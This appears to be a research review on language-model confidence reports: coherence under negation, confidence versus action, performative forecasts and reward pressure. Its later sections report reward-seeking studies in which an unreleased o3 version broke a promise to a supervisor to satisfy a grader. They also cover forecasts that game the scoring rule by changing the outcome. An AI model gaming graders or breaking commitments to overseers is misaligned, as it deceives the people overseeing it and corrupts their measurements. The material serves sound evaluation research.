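A model can pass some tests of negation by rejecting both a statement and its opposite. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this behavior on 204 logic puzzles, whose premises make a statement true, make it false or leave it uncertain. For each statement $A$, they read the model's probability of "yes" for $A$ and for its negation. The sum $c=P(A)+P(\text{not }A)$ measures commitment, and the violation is $\max(0,\,c-1)$, so a model whose sums never exceed 1 has no violations even if it reasons badly.

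A model counted as committed if one of the two probabilities was at least 0.60 and exceeded the other by at least 0.10. Otherwise its answer counted as "uncertain".

| Model | Accuracy | Committed | Accuracy when committed | Average sum | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 44.1% | 41.7% | 56.5% | 1.16 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 0.67 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.2% | 7.4% | 80.0% | 0.12 | 0.025 |
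| TinyLlama-1.1B | 34.3% | 79.4% | 34.6% | 1.70 | 0.698 |

Qwen2.5-3B would rank first if models were judged only by how few violations they had, but it gave a definite answer on only 15 puzzles. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy because "uncertain" is sometimes the right answer, and about 66 of its 78 correct answers were "uncertain". TinyLlama gave definite answers too often and had a violation on every puzzle.

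Larger models in the same family also committed less often. The committed share fell from 56.9% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 39.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version, while accuracy hardly changed. These models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

The violation measure ignores cases where the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to less than 1. This suits these puzzles because the premises may establish neither. For ordinary factual claims, the negation measure used earlier also counts sums below 1, so a model that gives 10% to both has an error of 0.8, but a model that always answers 50% still has no error.

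The remedy is to report how often the model commits to an answer and how accurate those answers are. Where labels exist, a proper scoring rule also penalizes uninformative hedging.

### Confidence that does not guide decisions

If a model reports 40% confidence but then acts as if it were certain, its reported confidence predicts its behavior poorly. The evidence on whether models act on their confidence seems contradictory at first.

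In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The models' confidence in the first round, measured from the probabilities of the answer options, predicted abstention in the second. Adding verbal confidence improved the prediction for all four models.

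To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, researchers altered activations inside Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed confidence down as far as the experiment allowed, and 7.0% when they pushed it up. This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that signal is purely confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak, so some of the effect may be a direct push towards or away from abstaining. The intervention also did not test whether verbal confidence has a causal effect.

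*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found large gaps between confidence and action in seven models. In one experiment, a model gave its probability for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. The models' bets matched the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and for several models less than half the time. Most had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the task. Deference to the market doesn't explain the result, because a model that moved its estimate partway towards the market price should bet less, but still on the same side.

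The other two experiments showed weaker inconsistencies. Models were only moderately more likely to use a reliable search tool when unsure and to stand by an answer when confident. Across the experiments, consistency of action correlated on average at 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with accuracy. Seven models are too few to estimate either figure well, but good calibration did not guarantee consistent action.

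In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers, using exam scoring like that proposed by Kalai and colleagues. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. If it loses 100, the threshold is 99%. The models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide.

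The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The scores are averaged over penalties of 10 or more and rescaled so that different penalties are comparable. The last column shows the results of applying the correct cutoff to each model's stated confidence.

| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit the confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, correct cutoff |
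|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful confidence signals and fail to use them. The failure is well supported, but it is doubtful that the signals are useful for these questions. Even with the correct cutoff, every model scored below the zero it would have earned by never answering, because its stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly.

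The studies conflict less than they appear to. Kumaran and colleagues mostly compared questions under the same instructions, and found that models abstain more where they are less sure. A model can do that and still fail to adjust its cutoff when the stakes change. When they gave GPT-4o a cutoff, it abstained more often as the cutoff rose, but it was far too cautious. With an instructed cutoff of about 46%, it abstained half the time even when it was 80% confident. Following a stated cutoff may also be easier than deriving one from a penalty.

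*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests a further explanation. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the four models without step-by-step reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer's token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

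A model's stated confidence and its actions can agree because both reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is true. Rewarding that agreement would not make either more accurate. When decisions matter, a developer can have a separate program compare the stated confidence with the cutoff for acting, provided the confidence is calibrated on similar questions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

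Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if the report doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the published probability is $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

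A forecast $p$ is honest here if it is still correct after publication. This means $f(p)=p$, where $f(p)$ is the probability of the event once $p$ is published. The condition holds at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is $(p-f(p))^2+f(p)(1-f(p))$.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
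| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The model gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but announcing it makes the outcome so predictable that the model still gains. A consistency penalty would not prevent this, because the model can also report a 0% chance of no run, so that its probabilities add up to 100%.

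Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is, under mild conditions, almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is bounded, but they show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

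Another remedy is to change the training procedure. Repeated retraining, in which each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed, has been shown to produce honest or nearly honest forecasts, because the model isn't rewarded for influencing the outcome. Training on events that have already happened also avoids the problem. The risk is greatest when a model publishes different forecasts and is rewarded for what follows each one.

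### Pressure from other rewards

Developers usually train a model with several rewards at once, and some may favour sounding sure. Suppose training adds a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence $c$ to the RLCR reward. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward becomes $2pc-c^2+bc$, which is highest at $c=p+b/2$. With $b=0.2$, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 70%. If it inflates its other reports by the same amount, the reports still agree with each other.

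Leng and colleagues found that a reward model preferred confident wording, which makes a bonus for such wording plausible. Training a model to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users even when they are wrong, might have a similar effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for confident language.

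Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 exam questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.38$). The model may have learned little sycophancy, since it had often corrected the planted answers before training. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, which would not reveal a change in verbal confidence. It is still unknown whether sycophancy training damages calibration. A developer can guard against such damage by measuring calibration after the last stage of training and keeping a confidence score in the reward until that stage ends.

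### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might also learn to give whatever report it predicts the grader will reward. During training, this can look exactly like honesty, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports. The difference would appear only when the model predicts that it won't be graded, or that it will be graded differently.

Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and a developer that preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in its grader's preferred style, the model is following the grader. They put the preferences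 in training documents because a model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

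These experiments covered coding style and honesty about tasks, not confidence scores, and the o3 versions were not the ones the public used. The experiments therefore don't show that any released model adjusts its confidence to suit a grader. They do show that reinforcement learning can make honest behaviour depend on what the model predicts will be rewarded. A developer could apply the same method to confidence, using one set of documents in which graders reward calibrated numbers and another in which they reward high numbers. If the model's confidence rose with the second set, it would be reporting the numbers it predicted would be rewarded.

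### How common this is

Much of this gaming is easy to detect. Empty answers lower accuracy, refusing to commit lowers coverage, and copying should disappear in a new chat. Models can also give useful confidence reports without special training. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, although each model made fewer than ten errors.

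Explicit reasoning about graders also seems rare in ordinary use. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes a review that confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with the coding tool Codex and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. The commenter suspects the rate was higher in models from around the time of o3. OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models.

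These counts include only what models write down. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of responses but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions therefore came with no written sign of the motive.

A more common problem may be that training improves the measure it targets and little else. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, compared several measures of whether a model's reasoning leads it towards the truth. One was consistency, measured by how well a second model could predict an answer from the first model's answers to other questions. The researchers tried to increase consistency by having a model repeatedly rewrite each answer with its other answers in the prompt. They also used a Brier reward to train models to forecast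 events.

About half the time, training that improved one quality did not improve the other quality tested, or made it worse. Only two pairs showed substantial transfer: increasing consistency on conceptual questions made answers less confused, and training on the accuracy of forecasts made forecasts more consistent. No training aimed at another quality, including consistency, made forecasts more accurate.

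This fits the theory of proper scores, in which coherence follows from accuracy but does not guarantee it. The study is only suggestive, and the paper calls it stage-setting. Its measure of consistency also differs from agreement between probabilities, and a language model judged some of the other qualities.

### What to report beside consistency

An evaluation of a consistency reward should also report:

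- accuracy, with the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer;
- AUROC, using the same fixed answers for every kind of confidence;
- the spread of confidence, since Kumaran found that more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's numerical reports on one exam were exactly 100;
- results in held-out formats, including separate chats, new wordings and kinds of report that the training did not reward;
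- behaviour under stakes, measured by how often the model answers as the penalty for a mistake rises, compared with the cutoff that its stated confidence implies.
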